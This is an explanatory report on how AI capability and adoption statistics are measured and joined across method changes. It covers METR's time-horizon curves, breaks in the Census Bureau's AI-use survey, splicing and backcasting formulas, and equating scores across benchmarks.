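METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They used item-response theory, a statistical method behind many exams, which estimates the questions' difficulty and the candidates' ability from the same set of answers. They assumed that the log odds of success depend on the gap between a model's ability and the task's difficulty. They let difficulty follow a curve in human time that can bend, plus one deviation for the task's family and another for the task itself. They also accounted for the correlation between repeated attempts at the same task, so a task with many attempts doesn't count for much more than a task with few.

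This curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that difficulty, in log odds, is 0 for a 3-minute task, 0.5 for a 30-minute task and 3 for a 5-hour task. A model with a 3-minute horizon has an ability of 0. To reach a 30-minute horizon, it needs to gain only 0.5, which raises its chance of success on 3-minute tasks from 50% to 62%. To go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, it needs to gain 2.5, five times as much, which raises its chance of success on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 92%.

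To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, rotating through all five. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, combining four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The bent curves scored better than the straight one in all twelve, even though the straight one was the common-slope version that had done best in Barry's tests. The advantage is clear only when all the models are pooled, since most of the differences for single models are too small to distinguish from noise.

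Most of the improvement came from six GPT-4-era models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The bootstrap could not have revealed this error because it used the straight line every time. For the strongest models the curves nearly coincide, so the finding changes the early part of the series much more than the current level.

Despite this, METR's published chart still tracks ability well. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and rescaled the result to fit METR's chart. It matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own horizons did. Equal vertical distances on METR's chart are therefore roughly equal steps in ability, but the time labels are slightly wrong and can't be trusted between about 2 and 30 minutes.

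Equal steps in ability may not be equally important to people, however. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Every score measures something related to capability and may stretch or compress differences in it. The objection also applies to item-response theory, because its unit is a fixed change in the odds of passing a test item, and the same change in odds may not be equally important at every level. A doubling of the horizon describes performance on METR's tasks, and judging whether it is as big an advance as the previous doubling takes separate evidence.

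### Estimates at the ceiling of the task suite

Once a model solves more than half of the longest tasks, its curve no longer crosses 50% within the suite, and the horizon becomes an extrapolation. Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite are 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and that the shorter tasks have already fixed the slope. The horizon then depends on how many of the 20 the model solves:

| Solved, out of 20 | Horizon with slope 1 | Horizon with slope 0.6 |
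|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 11 | 20 hours | 22 hours |
| 12 | 24 hours | 31 hours |
| 13 | 30 hours | 45 hours |
| 14 | 37 hours | 66 hours |

With the shallower slope, four extra tasks raise the estimate from 16 hours to 66. The slope matters more the further the estimate is from the data, and it depends partly on whether the model failed any one-minute tasks.

METR (2026) wrote in its February progress report that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, only weeks after releasing it. In March it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated the model's 50% horizon to be "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

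"At least 16 hours" means that the estimate lies beyond the length at which METR trusts its suite. The 95% interval begins at 8.5 hours, so METR is not 95% sure that the true horizon exceeds 16. When a safe minimum is needed, for instance for a rule that applies above some threshold, 8.5 hours is the right figure.

The interval also overlaps almost entirely with the one for Opus 4.6, and small gaps between models are meaningless even after accounting for the tasks they share. METR wrote in its January note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20% above the previous best.

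Instead of extrapolating, a publisher can report the 80% horizon, which stays within the suite's range of task lengths for longer (it is about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6). But the 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope, and Barry's alternative curves changed it more than they changed the 50% horizon. Noise in the human times also lowers it, perhaps by a fifth. The publisher can also report the share of long tasks solved, such as those of eight hours or more. This requires no curve, though it too has a limit, since the share will eventually reach 100%.

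Longer tasks are the lasting solution. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the frontier horizon doubles about every 3.6 months when measured with the longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues. But timing four attempts at a 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work, or about a month of one person's time. If METR used expert estimates instead, and these were as accurate as its earlier ones, a task labelled 40 hours would have an 80% chance of actually taking between 10 and 160 hours.

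Nguyen and Fithian warned in October that there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. Horizons would rise sharply with little real improvement if difficulty flattens again there, and would stall while models kept getting better if it climbs steeply. A straight-line fit would not show either pattern, but their plot of difficulty against human time would, as long as some models fail the new tasks and others pass.

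The update also includes tasks that call for judgment, and every model failed one of them. The models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. When every model fails a task, the result can show only that their horizons for that kind of work are short, not which model is closest to succeeding.

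## Finding a break and measuring its size

METR's newest time horizons differ from its earlier ones because METR tested newer models and gave them longer tasks. Measuring how much AI improved requires subtracting the effect of the longer tasks. That effect is the size of the series break, and publishers have to estimate it whenever they change how they measure.

### Where breaks come from

| What changed | Example | How to tell it from a real change |
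|---|---|---|
| Question wording | The Census Bureau broadens its question about AI use | Ask random halves of the sample the old and the new question |
| Sample | A telephone survey starts to include people without listed numbers | Compare only the people whom both samples cover |
| Test content | METR adds 73 tasks to its suite and removes 15 | Test the same models on both suites |
| Testing software | METR moves to another testing system | Run the same models on the same tasks in both systems |
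| Data source | An AI price series changes its source of prices, as happened in August 2026 | Collect prices for the same products from both sources |

Each check in the last column keeps the thing measured fixed and varies only the measurement. Surveyors have to do this when the survey changes, because they can't go back and ask firms what they would have answered in October 2025. But an AI tester can run an old model on a new suite much later, as long as the developer still offers the model. METR measured the effect of version 1.1 of its suite this way.

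The best place to look for breaks is in the publisher's own documents, such as old questionnaires, update logs and footnotes. The numbers alone can mislead, because a jump may be a real change, and a break may not show if it happened to cancel a real fall.

A series can break even when the wording of the question stays the same. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. But the second time, the question went only to firms that had not ruled out using AI in any of 15 business functions, according to the questionnaire in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025). The first round had concentrated on production, and the bureau had since changed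 its rules about who skips which questions. The two rounds therefore probably covered different groups of firms, which may account for the small differences.

### Three ways to measure the shift

Sometimes the raw data are still usable after a change, and the publisher can recalculate its figures. When METR corrected its regularization mistake in March 2026, it could refit its curves to the same attempts, so the difference between the old and new figures was exactly the effect of the correction. European statistical offices could do much the same when they adopted a new industry classification in 2008, by sorting the same firms under both systems.

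Recalculation is impossible when the way of collecting data changes. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) describes three methods that statistical agencies use in that case.

The safest way to measure a break is a full parallel run. The agency splits its sample at random, surveys one part the old way and the other the new way, and takes the difference between the results as the shift. Any real change in the world affects both parts equally. If the new method fails, the agency can still publish results from the old one. However, it must not adjust the new method during the run, or the measured shift will be for a method it no longer uses.

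Full parallel runs are expensive because small shifts take large samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift at the usual 5% significance level, a statistical agency needs a standard error no larger than the shift divided by 2.8. The Australian Bureau of Statistics wanted to detect a 2.5% shift in its count of unemployed people. That requires a standard error of 0.9%, so the bureau would have had to run both versions of its labour force survey at full size for 18 months.

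A cheaper method combines a small parallel run with a time-series model. The model starts from the estimate that the small run produced and improves it as more data arrive after the change. Van den Brakel and colleagues simulated this for the Australian survey:

| Parallel run | New survey's sample, relative to the regular one | Standard error when the run ends | Further months to reach 0.9% | Expected later revision |
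|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 20% | 2.79% | 18 | 5.8% |
| 12 months | 50% | 1.98% | 12 | 4% |
| 18 months | 50% | 1.38% | 9 | 2.7% |
| None | – | – | Never (levels off at about 1.2%) | – |

The last row is the third method, the model alone:

observed value = smooth trend + shift × (0 before the change, 1 after) + noise

An intervention model estimates how much a change shifted a series. Andrew Harvey and James Durbin used one in 1986 to estimate how a seat-belt law had affected road casualties in Britain. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a line to the old values, extends it past the change, and takes the average distance of the new values from that line as the shift. Agencies usually let the trend bend gradually instead of keeping it straight. The method costs nothing extra, but the estimate changes as new data come in, and with only one new value it is little better than a guess.

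The model counts every departure from the trend as an effect of the new method, so it assumes that nothing real jumped on the same date. If an agency changes its survey just as a financial crisis begins, part of the crisis ends up in the estimated shift. The standard error in the last row stops falling for the same reason, since later data cannot separate the shift from real movement in the month of the change. The more the trend moves from month to month, the more error remains.

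AI series move a lot from one point to the next. Weeks after METR moved to version 1.1 of its task suite, Claude Opus 4.6 more than doubled the record time horizon. An intervention model fitted to so few points would have attributed much of that increase to the new suite. METR did not need an intervention model because it had tested earlier AI models on both versions, in effect a parallel run.

A related series whose method did not change can also help measure a break. Researchers have combined Britain's labour force survey with its count of people claiming unemployment benefits to estimate changes in unemployment more precisely. Payment records such as Ramp's could be used in the same way for business use of AI. But this works only if the two series keep the same relationship over time, and the link between paying for AI and using it could easily change.

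### A Dutch redesign with and without a parallel run

In 2005 Statistics Netherlands replaced two surveys on crime and policing with a single new one. It ran the new survey in parallel with only one of the old ones (van den Brakel, Smith and Compton, 2008, *Quality procedures for survey transitions*).

The survey with a parallel run was a telephone survey that asked, among other things, whether people who had been in contact with the police were satisfied. In the first quarter of 2005, about 52,500 people answered the old survey and 5,500 the new one. The share of satisfied people differed by about 10% between the two surveys.

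That result was clear, as a rough calculation shows. If a third of the respondents had been in contact with the police and half of those were satisfied, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points, so even a five-point shift would have stood out. Almost all of that error comes from the smaller sample, so adding people to the old survey would hardly have reduced it.

The parallel run could not show what caused the shift, because the questionnaire, interview method and population had all changed at once. But the agency knew the size of the shift before anyone had to rely on the new figures. The interior ministry, one of the main users, decided to continue the old survey in 2006.

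The other survey measured how many offences people had suffered. It stopped at the end of 2004 because of budget cuts, so there were no parallel results to compare with the new survey. The measured number of offences then rose sharply while the government was pursuing a strong policy to reduce crime. Statistics Netherlands later had to use an intervention model to estimate how much of the rise came from the new method. When it next redesigned the survey, in 2008, it questioned about 6,500 people with the new design alongside 19,000 with the regular one.

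### The Census Bureau's AI question

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". According to Tabarrok, the share that said yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. On 17 November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead, and the first result was 17.3%. The bureau started a new series rather than continuing the old one.

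The old wording missed AI used in back-office work, and, as Ramp pointed out, a software company might not know how to answer a question about producing goods. Ramp says the bureau gave much the same reasons in its notice of the change.

The U.S. Census Bureau's request to the White House budget office, *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), records two rounds of cognitive tests of the longer set of AI questions the bureau was preparing for the same date. The second round ended on 20 June 2025. In a cognitive test, researchers ask a small number of people how they understood a question and arrived at their answer. This can reveal that a question is confusing, but the groups are too small to show how much a new wording would change the national percentage.

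Running both wordings in parallel could have shown how much the change affected the results, but the published figures contain no two-week period with results for both. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* dates the last value under the old wording to 5 October 2025, and the November questionnaire contains only the new wording. The 2025 government shutdown fell in between, so the two series are at least six weeks apart.

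The remaining option is the intervention model. Poleg estimates that the share had lately been rising by 4.4 percentage points a year under the old wording, which adds about 0.5 points over six weeks. Under the new wording it rose by about 8 points a year, which would add 0.9. The share under the old wording would therefore have been 10.5% to 11% in mid-November, and the shift was between 6 and 7 points.

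The assumption of no real jump is safe here. Real growth could explain the whole difference only if AI use had grown more in six weeks than in the previous two years. The St. Louis Fed also attributes the jump to the question. The model does well because the break is much larger than any plausible real change.

But the size of the shift varies by type of firm. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, finds that the share among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. That is a factor of 2.5, compared with about 1.7 for all firms, although some of that increase is real growth over the five months.

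It is also unclear whether the shift is a fixed number of points. If it is, the old question would have shown the same 8 points of growth a year in 2026 as the new one, almost double its earlier pace. If the new question instead multiplies the old answer by about 1.65, growth of 4.4 points a year on the old question becomes about 7 on the new one, and use of AI need not have accelerated much. The data can't settle this because there are no answers to the old question after October 2025. The choice between a fixed shift and a multiplier matters a great deal when joining the two series.

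On the same day, the bureau also added a one-off set of extra questions about AI, which ran until February 2026 and lengthened the form to about 20 minutes. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025) gives the usual time as about nine minutes. The extra questions came after the main one, so they probably did not affect how firms answered it, but they may have affected which firms finished the form.

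Running the old and new wordings in parallel would have had little downside. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses replied over the 12 weeks of extra questions, or around 19,500 in each two-week survey. If the bureau had sent the old wording to a random half of them, the standard error of the difference between the wordings would have been about 0.5 percentage points after one survey and 0.2 after all six, ignoring the effect of weighting. The standard error of each published figure would have temporarily risen by about 40%, because each wording would have had half the replies.

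The extra questions offer a partial substitute. They covered each firm's use of AI in 15 business functions, including the production of goods and the provision of services. Anyone with access to the individual replies could count the firms that used AI only in the other functions, and so estimate how much of the increase came from those functions. The estimate would be inexact, because the extra questions covered the last six months and the main question covered two weeks. Sales and marketing was the most common function, with 52% of AI users, while production was among the least common.

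In September 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo, based on the old question, showed AI use among the largest firms falling from about 14% in July to 12%. Some readers took this as a sign that adoption was stalling. The old series ended a few weeks later, so it will probably remain unclear whether the dip was noise.

### The second rewording

The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. To comply with a presidential order, it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. It also replaced general examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with business tasks such as marketing, forecasting and customer service. The unfamiliar name might lower the share of firms that say yes, and the more concrete examples might raise it.

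Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census figures, gives 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October, the last before this change. The next two values were 24.2% and 25.0%, the latter for the two weeks to 1 November. Their average is 24.6%, and the size of the shift depends on what the old wording would have shown:

| Assumed trend | Expected average for the two new surveys | Estimated shift |
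|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all 24 surveys since November 2025 | 24.2% | +0.4 points |
| Straight line through the last seven surveys | 25.4% | −0.8 points |
| Each group of firms rises as much in 12 weeks as the previous six groups did | 24.6% | 0.0 points |

The first two trends are both reasonable, but they imply shifts in opposite directions. Growth sped up during 2026, so a line fitted to the whole year is too low by October. A line fitted to seven surveys depends heavily on each one.

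The third estimate uses the survey's design. The bureau divides its sample into six panels that take turns, so each business answers every 12 weeks. The panel that answered first under the new wording had last answered for the two weeks to 26 July. In each of its three previous turns, its result was lower than the average of the surveys just before and after it. The dip to 24.2% therefore probably reflects which firms were answering, not the new wording. This assumes that the bureau, which replaces the panel's firms once a year, did not do so between these turns.

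Two surveys are too few to rule out a small effect. Detecting a shift of half a point would require a standard error of about 0.18 points. With the sample split between the two wordings and about 19,500 replies per survey, this would take 12 surveys, or about 24 weeks.

### Growth within one wording

Researchers can still study growth on either side of a break in the level. Poleg used only the old question and asked whether growth had changed before November 2025. Poleg fitted two straight lines that meet at some date, tried every date with at least ten surveys on each side, and kept the best fit. The slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around 25 August 2024.

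This is weak evidence that something happened in August 2024. With a survey every two weeks for about two years, Poleg had around 35 dates to choose from, and the best of 35 will look good even if nothing changed. Neighbouring dates give similar fits, so there are fewer than 35 independent chances, but still many more than one. Successive surveys also tend to err in the same direction, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence for a break. Poleg calls the breakpoint exploratory for these reasons.

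Two straight lines will also fit better than one whenever a series grows by a steady percentage. If the share had risen at a constant percentage rate from 3.7% to 10%, its slope would have averaged about 2.3 points a year before the August date and 3.7 after it. Poleg's two slopes differ more than that, so adoption may well have sped up by more than compounding would explain. The usual check is whether the pattern holds in later data, but there is none for the old question.

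The 24 surveys under the first new wording divide into four full rounds of the six panels. The survey's calendar sets the dividing dates, so they were not chosen by searching the results. The average share was 17.9% in the first round, then 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%, so the gains were 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5 points. If each round had about 117,000 replies, as the first did, the standard error of each average would be a little over 0.1 points, so the increase in the gains is too large to be noise.

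The extra questions ran during the first of these rounds and ended before the later ones began, so they can't explain the increase from 1.9 points to 2.5. If they raised the share of firms that said yes, they made the first gain look too small.

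## Joining an old series to its replacement

The Census Bureau's data on how quickly American firms took up AI between 2023 and 2026 come in two series. One ends at about 10% in October 2025, and the other starts at 17.3% six weeks later. An analyst can leave the gap, apply a splice, which is a rule for shifting one series to meet the other, or in some cases measure the past again with the new method. A backcast is an estimate of what the new method would have shown for earlier dates.

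Leaving a gap between the old and new series is the safest choice. In the chart described in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the line for the old question stops at a vertical dashed line, and the average of the first answers to the new question is a separate point on the other side. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) gives a growth rate only for the old question, 68% in the year to September 2025. A statistical office can also publish the size of the shift and leave the old figures unchanged. Van den Brakel and colleagues call this safe because it requires no assumptions about earlier years.

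If a statistical office doesn't join an old series to its replacement, everyone who needs a long series has to build one. A draft handbook from the UN Statistics Division warns that researchers then produce several competing histories. It recommends that the office join the series itself, because its staff know the data best.

### Difference, ratio and log-odds

Suppose both methods produced a value at some date T, the link date. O(t) is the old series at date t, N(T) is the new method's value at T, and S(t) is the spliced value at a date t before T. The odds of a share p are p/(1 − p).

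| Splice | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | S(t) = O(t) + N(T) − O(T) | The new method adds the same amount at every level |
| Ratio | S(t) = O(t) × N(T)/O(T) | The new method adds the same percentage at every level |
| Log-odds | odds of S(t) = odds of O(t) × (odds of N(T) / odds of O(T)) | The new method multiplies the odds by the same factor at every level |

A difference splice preserves the old series' rises in points and suits scales with an arbitrary zero, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A ratio splice preserves growth rates, and therefore doubling times, and suits quantities with no upper limit, such as spending or time horizons. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2006) considered this method unsatisfactory in theory but said it had the "charm of quick-and-dirty solutions".

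The log-odds splice suits shares because its result always lies between 0 and 100%. Splicing by ratio or by difference can give values outside that range. If the ratio at the link date is 1.7, a sector at 60% would become 102%. Subtracting 7 points from the new series to match the old level would turn a sector at 5% into −2%. However, van den Brakel and colleagues warn that log-odds can produce extremely large adjustments. If the share went from 1% to 3% at the link date, the odds tripled, and a value of 40% elsewhere in the series would become 67%.

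All three formulas assume that the shift measured at the link date also applied earlier. This is often wrong over long periods, since agencies tend to change a method because the world has changed. The UN handbook therefore describes a fourth method, interpolation, which assumes that the old method was right at some starting date and became less accurate afterwards. The correction factor changes steadily from 1 at that date to N(T)/O(T) at the link date.

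### Backcasting the Census Bureau's series

Goldschlag reports that 4.6% of firms were using AI at the beginning of 2024, under the old wording. The table shows the adjusted figure if the change in wording raised the answer from 10% to 17%. The interpolation assumes that the old question was accurate in September 2023, when the series began.

| Method | Early 2024 | Rise to 17% by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
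| Difference | 11.6% | 5.4 points, or 1.5-fold |
| Log-odds | 8.2% | 8.8 points, or 2.1-fold |
| Ratio | 7.8% | 9.2 points, or 2.2-fold |
| Interpolation | 5.0% | 12 points, or 3.4-fold |

The choice of rule matters far more than the exact size of the shift. The intervention model estimated the old question's result at 10.5 to 11% by mid-November, and using the middle of that range instead of 10% lowers the first three results by only about half a point.

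The new question also counts firms that use AI only outside production, so each result implies a share for that group in early 2024. The difference splice implies 7%, the same share as almost two years later, which is too high if firms were adopting chatbots for marketing and office work over that period. Interpolation implies 0.4%, which is too low because chatbots could already write advertisements in 2023. The true figure for the new question was probably near 8%, where the ratio and log-odds splices nearly agree, but the published series don't rule out 6% or 10%.

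The ratio has to come from the same survey. The St. Louis Fed calculated that the European ratio between production use and any use would turn the American 10% into 45.4%. Backcasting with that ratio would have put early 2024 at about 21%.

The shift also varies by industry. Allen found that the share rose at the break by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing. These figures imply that the odds rose by a factor of 1.7 in professional services and 2.8 in manufacturing. No single national number works for every industry, whichever formula a publisher uses, so each industry needs its own splice. The UN handbook also recommends splicing detailed series rather than totals.

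Ratio splices for separate industries don't add up to the national one, though. Suppose an economy had only these two industries, equal in size, with professional services starting at 8% and manufacturing at 4%. Splicing each industry by its own ratio gives 11.8% and 10.4%, which average 11.1%, while splicing the average directly gives 10.0%. Difference splices avoid this problem as long as the industries' weights stay fixed.

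Even a single industry can be too mixed for one splice. *Producing historical time series for STS-statistics in NACE Rev.2* (2009), a Dutch study of backcasting after Europe changed its industry classification, found that simple methods give reasonable approximations but do worse when a class contains very different firms, such as the lawyers, advertising agencies and engineers in professional services.

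The old series still shows how production use grew, and every backcast above depends on it. Ramp reports that a Census economist opposed the new wording because it meant losing track of the rise from 2023 to 2025, but it overstates the loss when it adds that changing a question makes the earlier data essentially worthless. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) leaves out the earlier period and reports only that use was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

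### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

Running old models on the new tasks is often a better way for a publisher of AI tests to join two series than using a formula. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced its first task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and only 102 of the original tasks carried over unchanged.

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models that had estimates on the first suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major scaffold changes. Others were so far behind the frontier at release that they would hardly have affected the trend.

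METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of the software alone, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. The changes in their horizons ranged from −35% (GPT-4o) to +34% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The average change was −6%, with a standard error of about 12%, so the switch had no clear general effect, but five models are too few to rule out an effect of 20%.

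METR also ran three of the five on the new tasks in both systems, which gives all four combinations. The horizons are in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones, which suggests that much of the difference is noise between runs. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes, which fits o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than GPT-4o. METR also compared scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them.

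The total effect was very different for weak and strong models. METR's announcement lists both values for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
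| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The seven ratios of new to old have a geometric mean of 0.96. A ratio splice, which multiplies the old series by that number, would have barely moved the series and left its doubling time unchanged. But the values for the weakest models fell and those for the strongest rose, so the new suite spread the models further apart. A straight line through the seven pairs on logarithmic axes has a slope of about 1.26 (95% interval roughly 1.1 to 1.45), so one doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.26 doublings on the new one. This estimate depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4.

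### Why the stitched trend hid the change

The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on METR's new suite and 165 days on the old one, which METR described as 20% faster progress. The doubling time is 21% shorter, but the growth rate is inversely proportional to it and so is 26% higher (165/131 = 1.26). Horizons grew 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new one.

METR points out that the new estimate, 131 days, lies within the old estimate's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this doesn't show that the difference is noise. The interval measures how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks.

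For the period since 2019, METR drew a hybrid trend, using the new estimates where it had them and the unadjusted old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, which could give the impression that the new suite had changed nothing.

The reason lies in how a fitted line works. A point affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date:

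change in slope = sum of (shift × distance from average date) / sum of (distance from average date)²

By this formula, revising the seven models above steepens the trend by about 0.55 doublings a year, which accounts for nearly all of the drop in doubling time from 165 days to 131. About three quarters of the effect comes from the two versions of GPT-4, because they are the earliest points and their estimates fell. Adding the three older models moves the average date back to about August 2023, between the two GPT-4 releases, so revising GPT-4 barely affects the slope. It also makes the denominator more than eight times larger. The same revisions then add only about 0.05 doublings a year, which would shorten the doubling time by about six days.

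The three older models were also never run on the new tasks. If the new suite had halved their horizons, much as it did for GPT-4, the same calculation would give a doubling time of about 174 days. The line through the seven pairs could be used to estimate their horizons on the new suite, and it would convert a one-minute horizon to 21 seconds. But the line is based on models with horizons of at least five minutes on the old suite, and nobody knows whether it holds for weaker ones.

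A single trend line fitted from 2019 onward also hides changes in pace. Its doubling time of 196 days implies 3.6-fold growth a year, but *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth at about 3-fold a year before 2024 and about 10-fold a year recently.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1 (Current)* offers the data for download and keeps version 1.0 under its own heading, so readers can try other ways of joining the two versions.

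### Chaining splices

A long series usually needs several splices, and their errors accumulate. If each link has an independent error of 10%, the error after four links is about 20%, because the squares of independent errors add. Errors in the same direction accumulate faster, so four links that are each 10% too high make the result 46% too high. Chain drift is the gap that builds up between a chained series and a direct comparison of its two ends.

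Linking an old AI series to its replacement through the record-holder alone is a likely source of drift. The record-holder's old score is usually too high by luck, so the ratio of its new score to its old one is too low. Scaling the old series by that ratio makes past values too low and exaggerates growth. With five equally able contenders, three such links would make growth look 3.4 times too large if errors are independent, or 1.9 times if their correlation is 0.75. Linking through several models, chosen without looking at their scores, removes this bias.

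The October 2026 rewording added a second link to the Census Bureau's series. It shifted the level, then about 25%, by an estimated −0.8 to +0.4 points. Adding this link to the ratio splice gives 7.6% to 7.9% for early 2024, so the second link contributes little error compared with the first.

Van den Brakel and colleagues describe how Statistics Netherlands redesigned its labour force survey in 2010 and again in 2012. The first change raised measured unemployment by 55,000 people and the second lowered it by 2,000. The office kept publishing at the old level until 2012, then moved the whole series to the new level, so users had to deal with only one break. The standard error of the published trend rose at each change, then fell as data accumulated.

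Linking an old series to its replacement is sometimes not worth the work. The Dutch travel survey had major breaks in 1999, 2004 and 2010, and only the 1999 break had a parallel run. Boonstra, van den Brakel and Das (2019), in *Multilevel time series modeling of mobility trends*, used a time-series model to estimate the effects of the other two. They started their series in 1999 because adding earlier data wasn't worth the work of modelling the 1999 break. They also postponed modelling the 2018 redesign because one year of data was too little to estimate its effect.

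Publishers should recalculate the old series when they can, rather than use a ratio to link it to its replacement. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a regularization mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less, so a single ratio would have been wrong for most of the models.

The simplest test for chain drift is to run an old model, if one is still available, on the newest suite and compare its score with its chained value.

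### How much overlap is enough?

Official guidance usually asks for at least a year of overlap. The methods for industry statistics in Eurostat's *Backcasting* require each country to classify firms under both the old and new systems for at least one year. The European Commission asks statistical offices to give users both sets of codes for at least 2025. ISTAT, the Italian statistics office, also requires a year's overlap when it links two labour force surveys, because a shorter one would miss seasonal effects.

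AI test results don't vary with the seasons, so the number and range of models measured in both series matter more than the length of the overlap. METR's seven pairs of old and new measurements scatter around the line fitted to them by about 26%. An average shift calculated from seven models would therefore have an error of about 10%, and halving that error would take 28 models. The models also need to cover the whole range of the old series. If METR had re-measured only models from 2025, it would have seen rises of 7% to 55% and missed the fall at the lower end.

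A model can link the two series only if both suites can measure it. Version 1.1's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours, so a model with a 40-hour horizon can't link it to a suite of longer tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon would fail nearly all the longer tasks, so it would also provide little information. The useful models have horizons of several hours, and publishers have to test these models on both suites before developers withdraw them.

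Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. A splice can correct for a different mix of similar tasks, but if the new tasks test a different ability, the publisher should start a second series and leave the first unchanged.

ISTAT could not recalculate old labour force figures person by person because the old records lacked information that the new definitions required. Publishers of AI indicators face a similar problem with retired models. They can rescore a model's old attempts from saved transcripts, but the transcripts contain no attempts at new tasks. METR ran o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks just before the models became unavailable, using its old software because there was no time to wait for the new software.

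Publishers can prepare for this by testing every important model on the newest suite as soon as its developer announces a retirement date. They can also include in each round a few models with downloadable weights, which they can store and run again years later. These models are usually some months behind the frontier, but they can still link two suites if both measure them well.

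## Putting many replaced benchmarks on one scale

METR can join two task suites by running the same models on both. That doesn't work for forty benchmarks written by different groups, because nobody has run older models on most of the newer tests, and testers rarely run newer models on old tests where they would score near 100%. A capability scale instead uses a statistical model to place the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests on a single line. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known example.

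### Equating two exams

School examiners had this problem first. Suppose this year's and last year's candidates sit different maths exams, and both groups average 60%. Either the groups are equally good, or one is stronger and had the harder exam. To find out, the examiners put the same 20 questions in both exams. If last year's group gets 50% of them right and this year's gets 60%, this year's group is stronger. Its exam must have been harder, so a mark of 60% on it shows greater ability.

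Examiners use shared questions, called the anchor, to put scores from different tests on one scale. They call this test equating. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists it as the existing solution for comparing AI models tested on different sets of questions.

Benchmarks seldom share questions, but many models take several benchmarks, and those models supply the link. In this invented example, only model B took both tests:

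| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | – | 60% |

Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, so the calculation uses natural log odds. On the old benchmark, B has log odds of 2.2 and A has 0. On the new one, C has 0.4 and B has −1.4. B is 2.2 above A and C is 1.8 above B, which puts C 4.0 above A although they have no test in common. C's expected score on the old benchmark is about 98%.

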